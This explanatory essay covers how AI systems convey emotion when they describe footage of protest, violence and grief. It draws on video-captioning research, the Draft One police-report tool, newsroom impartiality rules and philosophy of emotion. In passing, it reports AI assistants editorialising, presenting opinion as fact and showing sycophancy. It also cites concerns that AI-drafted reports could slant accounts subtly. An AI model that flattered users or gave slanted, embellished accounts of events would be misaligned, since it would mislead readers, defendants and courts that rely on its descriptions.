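# Emotional tone in AI descriptions of protest, violence and grief

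## What it means for a description to carry emotion

Emotional tone in AI descriptions is the feeling that a machine-written account of a video or event conveys through its choice of words and what it includes. AI models that process images and sound as well as text now summarise news clips and describe scenes to blind people, and related tools draft police reports. Some of the recordings they work from show protest, violence or grief. A model's wording can preserve, weaken or strengthen the emotional force of this material, and people disagree about which it should do.

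An invented clip makes the disagreement easier to follow. Someone films 40 seconds of a protest on a phone. For most of that time people chant. Then a police officer pushes a woman with both hands, and she falls onto the road. People around her scream, and a man whose voice is breaking shouts, "She did nothing!" A model could describe the clip in any of these ways:

- Flat: "At a protest, a woman falls after contact with a police officer. Bystanders react."
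- Charged: "A brutal officer hurls a defenceless woman to the ground as a horrified crowd screams in terror."
- Attributed: "At a protest, a police officer pushes a woman with both hands and she falls onto the road. People near her scream. A man, his voice breaking, shouts that she did nothing."

None of these contains an outright invention, although "defenceless" comes close. They would still leave three readers with rather different ideas of what happened.

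### Whose emotion is it?

Psychologists use the word affect for emotion or feeling of any kind. Depicted affect is the emotion that people in the footage show, here through the screams and the breaking voice. Evoked affect is what the footage, or a description of it, makes the audience feel. The two are often similar, since most people wince at a scream, but they can differ. A fellow marcher who watches the clip may feel fury where the crowd shows fear, while a police trainer may feel little and study the officer's footwork.

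When asked, people can judge the emotion they perceive in others separately from the emotion they feel. Saarimäki, Nummenmaa and colleagues (2025), in *Cerebral topographies of perceived and felt emotions*, had 16 women rate 39 film scenes in separate runs, once for the characters' emotions and once for their own. They give the example of a smiling villain, whose face shows pleasure while the viewer feels fear. They scanned the brains of 50 other women during the same scenes and found partly separate patterns of activity for perceived and felt emotion. Finnish-speaking women watching feature films differ from a news audience watching a real injury, but the distinction between perceived and felt emotion does not depend on the sample.

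The difference between the emotion readers recognise in a text and the emotion they feel matters for AI because the first is much easier to collect data on. *Happy Dance, Slow Clap* (2021), a paper on predicting how Twitter users react to posts, points out that readers can label the emotion they recognise fairly simply, but finding out what they felt takes self-reports or physiological measurements, which are costly and unreliable. Most emotion datasets at the time therefore recorded recognised emotion. A model that learns from such data gets little direct evidence of how a text affects its readers.

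Emotion can also come from the describer. "Brutal" and "defenceless" are evaluative wording, and since nobody in the clip says them, they express the describer's own judgement of the officer and the woman. "Hurls" is harder to classify. It describes motion and would be accurate if the woman had flown backwards, but for an ordinary push it exaggerates the force and hints at a judgement.

A description can keep any one of these and drop another. The attributed version keeps the depicted affect but has no evaluative wording. The sentence "The officer's use of force against the woman was unjustified" does the reverse, since it contains a severe judgement but is calm in tone and leaves out the screams. A description can also evoke strong feeling without any emotional vocabulary, as simply stating the woman's age would if she were eighty.

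Editing, music or narration can also add emotion to footage. In *How Soundtracks Shape What We See*, Ansani, Marini and colleagues (2020) showed 118 people a film scene in which a man with a neutral expression walks towards some windows. One group heard melancholic piano, another an anxious orchestral piece, and a third only the ambient sound. Viewers who heard the piano felt more empathy for the man, thought him more agreeable and supposed that he was remembering something. The anxious music produced nearly the opposite impression. A laboratory repeat with 92 people largely confirmed the results.

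Not every production choice has such a strong effect. In *An embodiment of the cinematographer* (2023), camera movement changed how immersed viewers felt but made almost no difference to how pleasant they found a scene. Still, the music result leaves a describer with an awkward choice between being faithful to the event and being faithful to the video as published. Suppose an activist posts the protest clip with ominous strings under it, or a broadcaster adds a voice-over about officers restoring order. A description of the video as published should mention the strings or the voice-over and tell the reader that an editor added them.

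### Measuring the difference

Researchers commonly place an emotion on two scales: valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and arousal, which is how intense it is. In *Effects of Playback Speed on Eye Movement Behavior During News Viewing*, Gurdián-Franceschi, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2026) used the usual nine-point versions, from very unpleasant to very pleasant and from very calm to very activated. They showed six Spanish television news clips to 146 people, some at normal speed and others at double speed. The double-speed group gave lower valence and higher arousal ratings, though the pictures and words were the same. The result deserves some caution because the researchers assigned speeds by day of testing rather than by person, and the double-speed group was on average more than six years older.

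Affective fidelity is how closely the kind and strength of emotion in a description match those of its source, so both valence and arousal matter. "The crowd grows uneasy" matches the valence of the screams but understates their arousal. "The crowd erupts in excitement" has about the right arousal but the wrong valence, which is a worse error.

Flattening means making a description less emotional than its source, as "bystanders react" does. Amplification means making it more emotional, as the charged version does when it adds horror and terror to a clip of people screaming. Editorialisation means adding a judgement or point of view that the source does not contain. It often accompanies amplification, but the sentence about unjustified force editorialises in a calm tone. Attribution means telling the reader whose emotion or judgement is being described. "She did nothing" is a claim about the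 facts, and it reads differently once the reader knows that a distressed man shouted it.

News organisations already look for some of these faults. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), a guide from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, lists the ways AI assistants go wrong on news questions. Under editorialisation, it gives a ChatGPT answer that called Donald Trump's methods of calculating tariffs "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. It also lists unattributed opinion and sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answer to the user's views or feelings even when that makes the answer less accurate. It has an entry for inappropriate tone, but the examples are of assistants talking down to the user. Flattening has no entry of its own, so an evaluator who came across "bystanders react"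 would have to record it as an omission of significant detail, and might well not record it at all.

### From video to text

Before a model describes a video, software usually picks out still frames for it. *Video understanding*, Google's guide for developers using its Gemini models, gives a default of one frame per second and warns that this may miss detail in rapid motion. A phone recording 30 frames per second would capture 1,200 frames of the protest, and the model would receive 40 of them. If the push lasts half a second, there is about an even chance that no frame shows it. The model would then have one picture of the woman standing and another of her on the ground. These would support nothing stronger than "a woman falls", so wording that seems timid may be the result of missing evidence.

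Other systems use less of the video. The one in *Do We Really Need Multimodal Emotion Language Models Larger Than 1B Parameters?* (2026) uses eight frames per video, which would be one every five seconds for this clip if they were evenly spaced.

AI descriptions of video can easily leave out screams. In *AVSCap*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had annotators write full captions for 1,226 videos of 30 to 120 seconds, split those captions into single events, and counted how many of the events appeared in captions by 13 models. Gemini-3-Pro covered 80% of the speech but only 28% of the sound effects and 40% of the music. Qwen3-Omni, a model whose weights are public, covered 49% of the speech and 9% each of the sound effects and music. A wordless scream is not speech, so it probably belongs with the sounds that models tend to leave out. Gemini-3-Pro also covered just under half of the events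 that tie a sound to something visible at the same moment. If a caption does not connect the screams in the protest clip to what is visible, readers could take them for general crowd noise. These omissions do not seem inevitable. Wang and colleagues trained a small model specifically on such material, and it covered 31% of the sound effects, compared with 7% for the model they started from.

Many systems turn the speech into a transcript, and some work from little besides the transcript. One of these is Draft One, a police report tool that Axon's *Draft One Product Card* advertises as having "Audio-Only Input". A transcript of the protest clip would keep the chants and the words "She did nothing!" but lose the break in the man's voice and, most likely, the screams. A transcript can also add things. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) describes a body camera that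 picked up *The Princess and the Frog* from a screen in the background. The department's AI tool then produced a report in which an officer became a frog. That mistake was easy to spot, but if the tool had mistaken an angry chant from across the road for a witness's words, an officer might not have corrected it.

Designers can try to put the lost tone back. In *Towards an Automated Multimodal Approach for Video Summarization*, Islam, Kakouros and colleagues (2025) built a system that samples one frame per second, transcribes the speech, tracks pitch and loudness, and labels the main emotion on the speaker's face. When selecting what to keep, the system gives more weight to words that coincide with a raised voice or a change of expression. It builds its text summary from sentences in the transcript, which suits the short job-interview clips they tested it on. In the protest clip, the emotion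 could help keep the man's shout in the summary, but the screams would be left out because the transcript has no sentence for them.

The newest Gemini models have another mode, which Google recommends for long recordings. The model moves through the video and loads transcript, frames or sound only when the user's request requires them. If the 40 seconds were part of a three-hour livestream, a model asked what the speakers had argued might never load the moment when the woman fell.

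Next the model writes the description, and its training shapes its choice of words. In preference training, developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the kind of answer people choose. Often a second model learns to predict those choices and does most of the rating. If raters generally like measured or vivid prose, the model can pick up that style and use it even where it does not suit the footage.

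Training by reward can change the emotional wording of a model's description of the same footage. In one example from *Do We Really Need Multimodal Emotion Language Models Larger Than 1B Parameters?*, a model first described an anxious person with a mix of urgency, excitement and enthusiasm. After reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, it described tension and concern. In another example, the same training made the description of a neutral person shorter and more neutral. Both examples were hand-picked, so they do not show how often this happens. The choice of reward also seems to matter. *MECap-R1* (2025), a paper on a system that writes captions about a speaker's emotion, includes a case in which the version trained without a reward for emotional accuracy described a calm speaker as the opposite of calm.

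Often a last step shortens the description into a summary or headline, and attribution is an obvious cut because the sentence still reads well without it. "A man shouts that she did nothing" becomes "the woman had done nothing", which presents a bystander's protest as the system's own finding. Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist record this kind of slip in text. Microsoft's Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history, when its source was an interview with a politician who held that opinion.

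### Where the descriptions go

A flat sentence can be right in one setting and harmful in another. People who ask a news assistant about the protest are forming a view of who was at fault, and many will never open the clip. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* cites a Reuters Institute estimate that 7% of online news consumers got news from AI assistants in 2025, including 15% of those under 25. In the tests behind the BBC and EBU guide, journalists from 22 public broadcasters found a significant problem in 45% of more than 3,000 answers. That figure covers all kinds of faults, including sourcing, so it doesn't measure tone, but it suggests that readers should not rely on an assistant to preserve the finer points of a source.

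A blind person may have no way to compare the wording with the picture, so a flat description withholds something that sighted viewers get from the picture itself, and a charged one is hard to correct. A police report can reach a prosecutor and a court, where the choice between "contact" and "pushes" may affect whether anyone faces charges. A restrained description can be easier on content moderators and human rights investigators, who review graphic material all day, because it lets them decide whether they need to watch the footage at all, provided that it still makes clear how bad the footage is.

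There are three broad positions on how AI descriptions should handle emotion. The first is that a system should describe what happened in neutral words and leave the feeling to the audience. The second is that emotion is part of what happened, so a description that omits it is inaccurate. The third is that the system should report emotion but always attribute it, and let users choose how much of it they want.

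Much of the disagreement is factual. The case for neutral wording is weaker if blind audiences lose a great deal from it, and stronger if charged words easily change what people believe and do. Anyone who wants models to change needs to know whether they currently flatten or amplify emotion. The second and third positions both assume that a model can tell from footage what people feel, or at least what they show. If it confuses fear with excitement, "people look frightened" is a guess, even though it attributes the fear to the people in the footage. All three positions assume that the tone of a description depends on the footage, so none would accept a model that writes "brutal" for a user who sounds angry and "contact" for one who sounds sceptical.

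## The case for neutral description

Supporters of neutral description think the reader, rather than the AI, should supply the judgement and the feeling. They can hold this view and still think that emotion is important and that the woman's fall in the protest clip was serious. In their view, "a police officer pushes a woman with both hands and she falls onto the road" is a good sentence, and adding "brutal" would make it worse even if the officer really was brutal.

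### Why leave the feeling to the audience?

One reason for neutral description is that readers should judge for themselves. If they learn that an officer pushed a woman with both hands, they can decide whether it was an outrage, an accident or a fair way to clear a road. The phrase "a brutal officer" gives them a verdict first, which they have to set aside to think about the act, and that is hard if they haven't seen the clip. The news agency Reuters has long defended avoiding emotive words on the grounds that its reporters should describe what people did and let readers draw their own conclusions. How much charged words sway people is a question for experiments, but the argument does not depend on a large effect. A reader who has all the facts can still conclude that the officer was brutal.

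An AI assistant also serves people who disagree with each other. The officer's brother and the woman's brother may ask the same assistant about the same clip. A newspaper with a known slant can call the officer brutal because its readers chose the paper and can allow for the slant. A general-purpose assistant has no such understanding with its users. If the officer's brother notices the word "brutal", he has a reason to doubt the rest of the description, including the push, which he most needs to accept. This neutrality applies only to verdicts, so the assistant should still report the push even if one brother denies that it happened.

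Any lean in a system's wording is more serious when many people read it. Suppose a thousand reporters describe the protest. Some write "shoves" and others "nudges", so their leanings partly cancel out. If they all use the same model, and it is slightly more likely to write "shoves" when the person pushing wears a uniform, their accounts all lean the same way, and readers who compare several will find that they agree.

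The argument from scale also applies to flat wording, though. A model that habitually writes "contact" would spread that word just as widely, so the argument shows only that consistent errors matter, whether they add too much emotion or remove it. Supporters of neutral wording still need a reason to think that too much emotion does more damage than too little.

One reason to prefer neutral description is that exaggerated wording is harder to catch than a plain factual error. If a description names the wrong street, somebody can check a map and ask for a correction. Hardly anyone asks a publisher to correct "hurls" to "pushes". Because the word is not plainly false, even a reviewer who compares the sentence with the footage may let it through. Murphy and O'Brien (2024), in *Cops are using AI to write reports*, worry that AI could add convincing falsehoods that are hard to notice. An exaggerated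 verb is even harder to notice. A sensible precaution is to use words that a second person could check against the recording.

That precaution also rules out some flat words. "Contact" is hard to fault because it is technically true, but it conceals who did what to whom, and experiments suggest that such wording can change whom readers blame. The argument from hidden errors therefore favours specific verbs over mild ones, and it does not support defining neutrality as the gentlest available wording.

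### What news organisations ask of reporters

The BBC's rule on the word "terrorist" is a good example of detachment in practice. Sela's *Why Does the BBC Refuse to Call Palestinian Attacks 'Terrorism'?* criticises the rule but quotes it at length. The BBC told its journalists to take care with language that carries value judgements and not to use "terrorist" without attribution, since the word can be "a barrier rather than an aid to understanding". They should instead convey "the full consequences of the act by describing what happened". A staff briefing repeated the rule after the attacks of 7 October 2023, when the BBC faced heavy criticism over it. The briefing recommended words such as "bomber", "gunman" and "kidnapper", according to Jewish News' *BBC issues new reporting guidelines to staff covering the Israel-Palestine conflict*.

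None of those words is soft, and a report that follows the rule can still say how many people a gunman killed and what their families found afterwards. Those details may well upset readers more than "terrorist" would. The reporter leaves out their verdict but keeps the facts that evoke feeling, and can quote a survivor who says "terrorist". A BBC reporter describing the protest clip this way would drop "brutal" and "defenceless" but keep the two hands, the fall and the screams.

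The BBC's revised guidelines took effect in September 2025, according to its *Changes to the Editorial Guidelines following consultation* (2025). In the new edition, *War, Terror and Extreme Violence, disaster and disorder* has separate guidance on language, identifying victims and violent protests. Choosing words is therefore only one of several decisions a reporter has to make about such events.

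Other codes deal with grief and graphic material mainly through what a reporter shows and how the reporter treats people. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American body, asks its members to show compassion for people whom coverage may affect and to avoid pandering to lurid curiosity. A reporter can do both by leaving out a close view of a father's face as he identifies a body. Neither request requires the reporter to use sad adjectives or hide that the father wept. The Associated Press has told journalists to avoid the vague jargon "officer-involved" and say specifically what happened. An editor who follows that advice would object to "contact with a police officer" about as strongly as a BBC editor would object to "brutal".

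*Impartiality*, part of the BBC's 2025 guidelines, states that impartiality does not mean "detachment from fundamental democratic values", such as freedom of expression and the rule of law, although staff must stay impartial on controversies over how to apply them. So a BBC reporter does not have to treat the right to protest as an open question, but should not take a side on whether the police were right to clear a particular road.

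The BBC's guidance note *Impartiality* distinguishes personal views, which news staff may express only in exceptional circumstances, from eyewitness accounts, assessments based on evidence and professional judgements. This lets a human reporter include a good deal of emotion. A reporter who was there can write that the crowd was frightened, because she saw their faces and heard them. An AI model would have trouble using the same exception, because it was not there and may have had only 40 still frames and a transcript to work from. If its evidence is that limited, it has more reason for restraint than the reporter does.

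### What AI developers ask of models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the latest version, dated 29 October 2026, which centres on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model may take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

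The value of human agency is similar to the argument that readers should judge for themselves. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The value of care includes following the relevant social and professional norms. A model that followed these norms could use a different tone for different jobs, because reporters, police officers and people who describe films for blind audiences have different norms.

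The objectivity rule predates the 2026 Model Spec. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* describes a section of an earlier version headed "Assume an objective point of view", and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the company wanted its models to avoid steering users with an agenda. The larger change in 2026 is that OpenAI retired most of its detailed guidance on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the versions similar in philosophy and in practice, but objected that the deleted material included kindness and love of humanity, which he does not regard as matters of style. His objection has some force for footage of grief, where a kind describer and an indifferent one might choose different words for the same body.

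*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports that OpenAI's evaluation of political bias counted amplifying a user's emotional political language as a fault. The article criticizes OpenAI for never defining "bias". Without a definition, it is hard to know whether a model that replaced "killed" with "died" would have passed.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, according to a passage from *Claude's Constitution* (2026) quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*. Claude should lean towards balanced information on political questions and generally keep its political opinions to itself unless asked, "in the same way that most professionals interacting with the public do". Anthropic also prefers neutral terms to politically loaded ones.

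These rules clearly support the neutral position where people disagree about politics. They are less helpful with a clip of a funeral, where nobody disputes anything. A model could be objective and even-handed while writing either "a mother sobs over her son's coffin" or "a woman stands beside a coffin". Readers also can't assume that models follow the rules. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, and when it measured compliance with an earlier version, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s.

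### Draft One and the neutral police report

Police reports are supposed to be neutral, and the company Axon has measured whether AI makes them so. Its product Draft One uses an OpenAI language model to turn the transcript of a body-camera recording into a first-person narrative, with gaps marked for details that the officer must add. The officer edits the draft, swears to its accuracy and submits it.

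Axon restrained the software in two ways. The product it launched in 2024 used only sound. The company had also experimented with having AI describe the video, but its chief executive, Rick Smith, told Murphy and O'Brien that some of the results were insensitive, though not "overtly racist". Axon also turned down what one of its managers called the "creativity dial", so that the model would embellish less. This is probably the setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word. Turning it down makes the wording more predictable but not necessarily neutral, since a predictable model will use "made contact with" if police reports usually do.

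Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* presents the company's double-blind study of 59 reports that officers wrote alone and 59 that officers edited from Draft One's drafts, matched by type of incident. Twenty-four outside experts in policing, criminal law, and equity and inclusion rated the reports without knowing which were which. Each report had two raters, who scored it from 1 to 5 on five qualities.

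Two of the five criteria concern tone. For neutrality, a report had to present information in an unbiased manner, "avoiding any tone or toxic language that may suggest prejudice or signaling". For objectivity, it had to contain no opinions or subjective statements without supporting justification. A fully neutral report scored 5, and the score fell roughly with the number of biased elements, to 4 for one or two slight ones, 3 for three or four, 2 for five or six, and 1 for seven or more. Axon separately counted words suggesting vigorous action by suspects, such as "run" rather than "walk" or "sit", and adjusted for the number of such descriptive words in each report.

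| Measure | Officer alone | With Draft One |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |
| "Very active" words about suspects | 1.9 | 0.76 |

The differences in terminology, coherence and "very active" words were statistically significant. The experts rated the two groups of reports practically the same on neutrality and objectivity, so they did not find the reports written with Draft One more neutral. Neither group was free of bias, as about half of the neutrality ratings fell short of the top mark (51% for officers alone and 53% with Draft One).

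Axon suggests that the drop in "very active" words may better protect a suspect's right to be presumed innocent. That is possible, but the study does not rule out that the drop made reports less accurate. If a suspect ran, a report that says "moved" leaves out information. The two sets of reports also described different incidents, so the suspects in the Draft One set may have run less. The word count covers 66 officer reports and 49 Draft One reports, while the rest of the study uses 59 of each, and Axon does not explain the difference.

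A more basic limitation is that the experts rated only the text of the reports, not how well the reports matched the recordings. A report that reduced a scream to "the subject responded verbally" could score 5 for neutrality. The expert might lower the completeness rating for the omission, but only if they could guess from the text that something was missing.

Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, presents the American Civil Liberties Union's (ACLU) objections, including that a draft without any explicit error could still "spin things in subtle, biased directions" that the officer does not notice. The bias could come from the model's training or from the transcript, since speech recognition makes more mistakes with Black English. It could also come from Axon's instructions to the model, which the company had not published. Stanley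 points out that nobody outside the company could rule out an instruction to avoid portraying officers as violating the Constitution. A report that followed such an instruction might still have a calm tone.

Stanley also argues that a police report should include the officer's subjective impressions. Whether a person seemed hostile or meek, frightened or bold, can decide whether prosecutors bring charges, and the officer's memory is a separate source of evidence from the camera. If AI writes the report from the recording, the court gets the recording and a summary of it, and may never get an untouched version of what the officer perceived. This is an argument against purely neutral description even in a document that should be impartial, though the ACLU wants the impression included only if it is really the witness's own. Stanley suggests that officers could dictate their own accounts and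 let software transcribe them.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One did not save its drafts. The officer pasted the text into the report, and the original disappeared when the window closed. If the finished report said that a man "became aggressive", no record would show whether the phrase came from the officer or the software. An Axon executive had told prosecutors that this was deliberate, because stored drafts would create "disclosure headaches". Supporters of neutral wording should consider this a serious defect, because errors of tone are already difficult to notice, and without the draft nobody can count them or trace them to their source.

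### Can a description be neutral at all?

A describer who avoids every loaded word still has to choose what to mention and what to put first. Most of the protest clip shows people chanting. A summary can present it as a peaceful protest with one incident by beginning with the chants, or as an incident of police force by beginning with the push. Quoting the man who shouts "She did nothing!" gives his side, but omitting him leaves out the only comment anyone makes on the push. The person filming had already made similar choices. Stanley notes that even body-camera video is not objective, because what it shows depends on the camera's angle and when the officer turns it on.

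A sample report on the cover of Axon's study shows how a stance can get into bland prose. It describes a traffic stop in which the driver "acknowledged the infraction and expressed unawareness of the speed limit". The wording isn't toxic or opinionated, but "acknowledged the infraction" amounts to an admission. A defence lawyer would have good reason to complain if the driver's actual words were "Sorry, I didn't know".

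Supporters of neutrality can accept all of this and still argue that some descriptions are more neutral than others. Axon's scale depends on this, since it rates a report with two slightly biased phrases above one with six. A describer who cannot be perfectly neutral can still remove "brutal", just as a judge with political opinions can still try to be fair.

The reply is sound, but counting biased phrases is a poor way to measure how biased a description is. One "unprovoked" could matter more to a court than five clumsy adjectives, and the count misses whatever the writer toned down. A better check would be to show both brothers the footage and ask whether the sentence is accurate and whether it omits anything important. Both could probably accept "pushes a woman with both hands", but the officer's brother would reject "hurls" and the woman's brother would reject "contact". The check fails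 with people who refuse to accept what the footage shows, but it treats flattening and amplification as equally serious faults, which Axon's criteria do not.

A deeper objection is that some evaluative words are accurate. Times Higher Education's *The BBC's commitment to impartiality sets an example for social science* recalls a dispute over the sociologist Max Weber, who wanted social scientists to avoid evaluative terms. The philosopher Leo Strauss answered that they would then be unable to describe concentration camp guards as cruel, and that an account without the word would misdescribe what the guards did. The BBC's rule suggests describing the guards' acts in full instead, so that no reader needs the word. That works in a long report. A one-line summary has no room for the acts, and if it also avoids "cruel", it may end up as "guards mistreated prisoners", which is milder than the truth.

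The emotions of people in the footage are similarly hard to describe neutrally. Screams are audible, so a neutral description of the protest should include them. "In terror" is an inference, and a cautious describer would leave it out, much as the traditional rule of objectivity in audio description would advise. But "people scream" on its own could describe a concert, and a describer worried about that ambiguity may choose the vaguer "bystanders react".

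## The case for conveying emotion

People who want descriptions to convey emotion object to "bystanders react" because it is inaccurate. The crowd in the protest clip screamed, but a reader of that phrase might picture a few people turning their heads. On this view, a describer should report the screams as well as the push because both were part of the event. The charged version may still exaggerate what happened.

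The argument has four steps:

1. Some events merit grief, fear or anger.
2. A reader who learns the facts of such an event without its gravity has misunderstood it.
3. A flat description gives readers the facts without the gravity.
4. So a flat description can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true.

Nearly everyone accepts step 1 for grief, though some philosophers reject it for anger. Critics usually attack step 2 or step 3. Against step 2, they say that a reader who knows what happened has understood it, and that the reader's feelings are a separate matter. Against step 3, they say that enough plain facts already show how grave an event was. The BBC makes this second argument when it asks reporters to describe an attack in full instead of calling it terrorism.

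### When an emotion fits

Philosophers say that an emotion fits when its object is the way the emotion presents it. In *How Emotions Grasp Value*, Kauppinen (2024) contrasts fear of an escaped gorilla, which fits, with fear of an overfriendly poodle, which doesn't. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish whether an emotion fits from whether it is morally acceptable. Envy fits when a rival has something good that you lack, even if it is wrong to feel it. A review of their book *Rational Sentimentalism* gives the example of a racist joke, which may be funny even though there are moral reasons not to be amused. In a 2000 paper, which Yao quotes and disputes, they call the two assessments "logically distinct" and warn against the "moralistic fallacy" of concluding that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it.

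A police chief who fears a riot may have a good reason to want calm coverage of the protest, but the risk of a riot doesn't show that anger at the officer is mistaken. Likewise, even if the anger is fitting, that doesn't show that a describer should stir it up. Supporters of emotional description need a further reason, and the one given in step 2 is based on what the reader understands.

*The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan, 2018) gives the most detailed account of when anger is apt. If a friend lets you down, disappointment implies that you wish they hadn't, but anger implies that they did something wrong. Anger is therefore apt only if someone did do something wrong. The angry person must also know about the wrong, be angry because of it, and be angry in proportion to it, which rules out lifelong fury at a friend who lied about liking your cooking.

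Srinivasan argues that anger can be apt even if it often makes things worse. She opens with a 1965 debate between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley. Baldwin described what white Americans had done to black Americans. Buckley did not dispute it, but asked what good could come of dwelling on it. Srinivasan objects that Buckley changed the subject from whether the anger was justified to whether it was useful.

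Two of her conditions apply to the protest clip. A reader who learns only that a woman fell "after contact with a police officer" doesn't know that he pushed her, so if the push is a reason for anger, the reader is unaware of it. The word "pushes" supplies that fact. The requirement of proportion counts against "hurls", which invites more anger than an ordinary push deserves. In *True Blame*, Clarke and Rawling likewise say that fitting blame can be neither an overreaction nor an underreaction. They also point out that two people can represent an offence in the same way and still blame the offender to different degrees. Similarly, two descriptions can agree on every fact and differ in force.

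Srinivasan also describes how bigots dismiss angry people by treating the anger as a symptom of bad character, so that nobody asks what the person is angry about. A describer can do this by accident by writing "an agitated man shouts," which conveys the man's emotion but not his reason for it. The description could instead include the reason, as in "a man shouts that she did nothing."

Martha Nussbaum, another philosopher, denies that ordinary anger is ever apt, because she thinks it includes a wish for the offender to suffer. Srinivasan answers that someone betrayed by a friend may only want the friend to recognise the hurt, which seems right in many cases. A bigger difficulty in applying Srinivasan's paper here is that she writes mainly about victims of injustice and largely sets aside uninvolved third parties, a group that includes most news readers. She warns, though, that limiting apt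 anger to wrongs close to us can turn into "a troubling moral parochialism".

### Knowing and grasping

Srinivasan imagines a person who has all the correct moral beliefs and always acts on them, but feels nothing about injustice. She says this person has done nothing wrong but is missing something, much like someone who knows that a piece of music is beautiful but cannot appreciate it.

Kauppinen develops this into a theory. In one of his examples, from *Les Misérables*, the ex-convict Jean steals a coin from an orphan boy. Kauppinen says that Jean knows at once that the theft is wrong but grasps its wrongness only later, when he lies awake weeping with guilt, and that full grasp requires a fitting emotion. He reasons that values call for a response, as danger calls for escape, so an experience that fully reveals a value must feel good or bad and prompt us to respond. He can't think of anything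 other than feelings that does both. As further evidence, he notes that our feelings barely grow with the number of victims, and that we are also poor at grasping how much worse a thousand deaths are than one.

Even if Kauppinen is right, he doesn't quite establish step 2. Jean had no false belief about the theft, and similarly, a reader who feels nothing about the protest may understand it incompletely without *misunderstanding* anything. Kauppinen himself mentions the awkward case of people who are good at handling a threat and seem to grasp the danger without fear. A paramedic watching the clip might see better than anyone how badly the woman could have hurt herself, and stay calm.

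A weaker version of step 2 is easier to defend. It requires readers to realise how serious the event was, whether or not they feel anything about it. "Bystanders react" doesn't meet even this requirement, because most readers would guess that little had happened. But the weaker version doesn't justify choosing words for the feelings they produce.

Kauppinen's theory also gives a reason for caution. He thinks emotions direct us to act and to treat something about their object as a nearly decisive reason for acting. He regards this as useful, because someone who feels how wrong it is to cut off water to a million enemy civilians will find it harder to make excuses for doing so. The same pressure would be dangerous if a model had the facts wrong, because making a million readers angry at an officer also pushes them to respond to him in some way.

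### The journalism of attachment

Martin Bell covered the siege of Sarajevo for BBC television in the 1990s and came to believe that war reporters should not aim for detachment. In radio talks in 1997 he called for a "journalism of attachment", one that "cares as well as knows" and would not "stand neutrally between good and evil, victim and oppressor". Prospect (1997) quotes these lines in a hostile column, along with Bell's insistence that such journalism does not take sides. A reviewer in The Independent noted that Bell supported impartiality but opposed objectivity, and found the distinction precarious. Perhaps Bell meant that reporters should hold all parties to the same standard and say plainly which of them had committed a massacre.

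In practice Bell sometimes went further. In his last broadcast from Bosnia, in April 1996, he said that diplomatic delay had cost lives and that some use of force would be necessary if the parties did not agree. When the interviewer in Prospect's *Martin Bell* (2004) said this was an opinion, Bell answered that it came from three and a half years of experience. The interviewer then asked whether a reporter who thought the European Union was ruining Britain could campaign in the same way. Bell said that was a columnist's job, but he never explained very clearly how the two cases differed.

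Bell's BBC colleagues disagreed about attachment. Rageh Omaar, who reported from Baghdad during the Iraq war, wished he had editorialised more, while Fergal Keane had grown tired of "heart on the sleeve journalism". Allan Little, who also reported from Bosnia, shared Bell's view that other countries should have intervened there. But he thought a BBC reporter's task was to show that the Serbs' drive for territory was the main cause of the war, after which "the conclusion would speak for itself". Little's approach is far from flat description, since naming the party most responsible is a serious charge, but that charge is easier to check than a tone of outrage.

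Bell's practical advice to young correspondents, recorded in Frontline Club's *Martin Bell*, is closer to Little's approach than the slogan suggests. He told them to use one striking image for a shocking story, know when to stop talking, and not editorialise. But he also said tone of voice is key, so he expected some of the feeling to come from the reporter.

An AI model can't claim Bell's authority or use the BBC's exception for eyewitness accounts. *Reporting from Bosnia* (von Oppen, 2009) argues that even Bell overlooked the particular responsibility of a reporter as a secondary witness. The part of Bell's case that does apply to an AI model is the claim that a detached account can leave out something true.

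In Nieman Reports' *When My Family Became My Newsroom* (2026), the Palestinian journalist Athar Abu Samra describes covering the war in Gaza from Cairo, partly through daily calls to her family, and then returning to live through it. She learned from news reports that communications had collapsed, and from her family how rumours spread and how people managed when they could not reach each other. She accepts that distance can help a reporter think clearly, but doubts that it is the only route to understanding, and writes that "facts alone rarely explain how a war is lived". Yet the calls mostly gave her more facts, of the kind that summaries tend to cut first.

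### Suffering at a distance

Writers on images of suffering have long disagreed about whether feeling helps an audience understand. In *On Photography* (1977), the essayist Susan Sontag argued that repeatedly seeing pictures of atrocity deadens people's response. She questioned that claim in *Regarding the Pain of Others* (2003). She also wrote there that compassion withers unless people can act on it, and that photographs haunt us while narratives can make us understand. A written description turns footage into narrative, so on her later view it could give readers an understanding that the pictures don't.

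The writer Michael Ignatieff, whom Prospect quotes, thought television had become the main link between suffering strangers and the consciences of people in safe countries. But he thought it was better at showing corpses than at explaining why people had killed, and he worried that viewers could come to feel the world was too crazy to think about seriously. If he was right, a description that conveys horror but omits its causes may produce resignation instead of the concern the describer hoped for.

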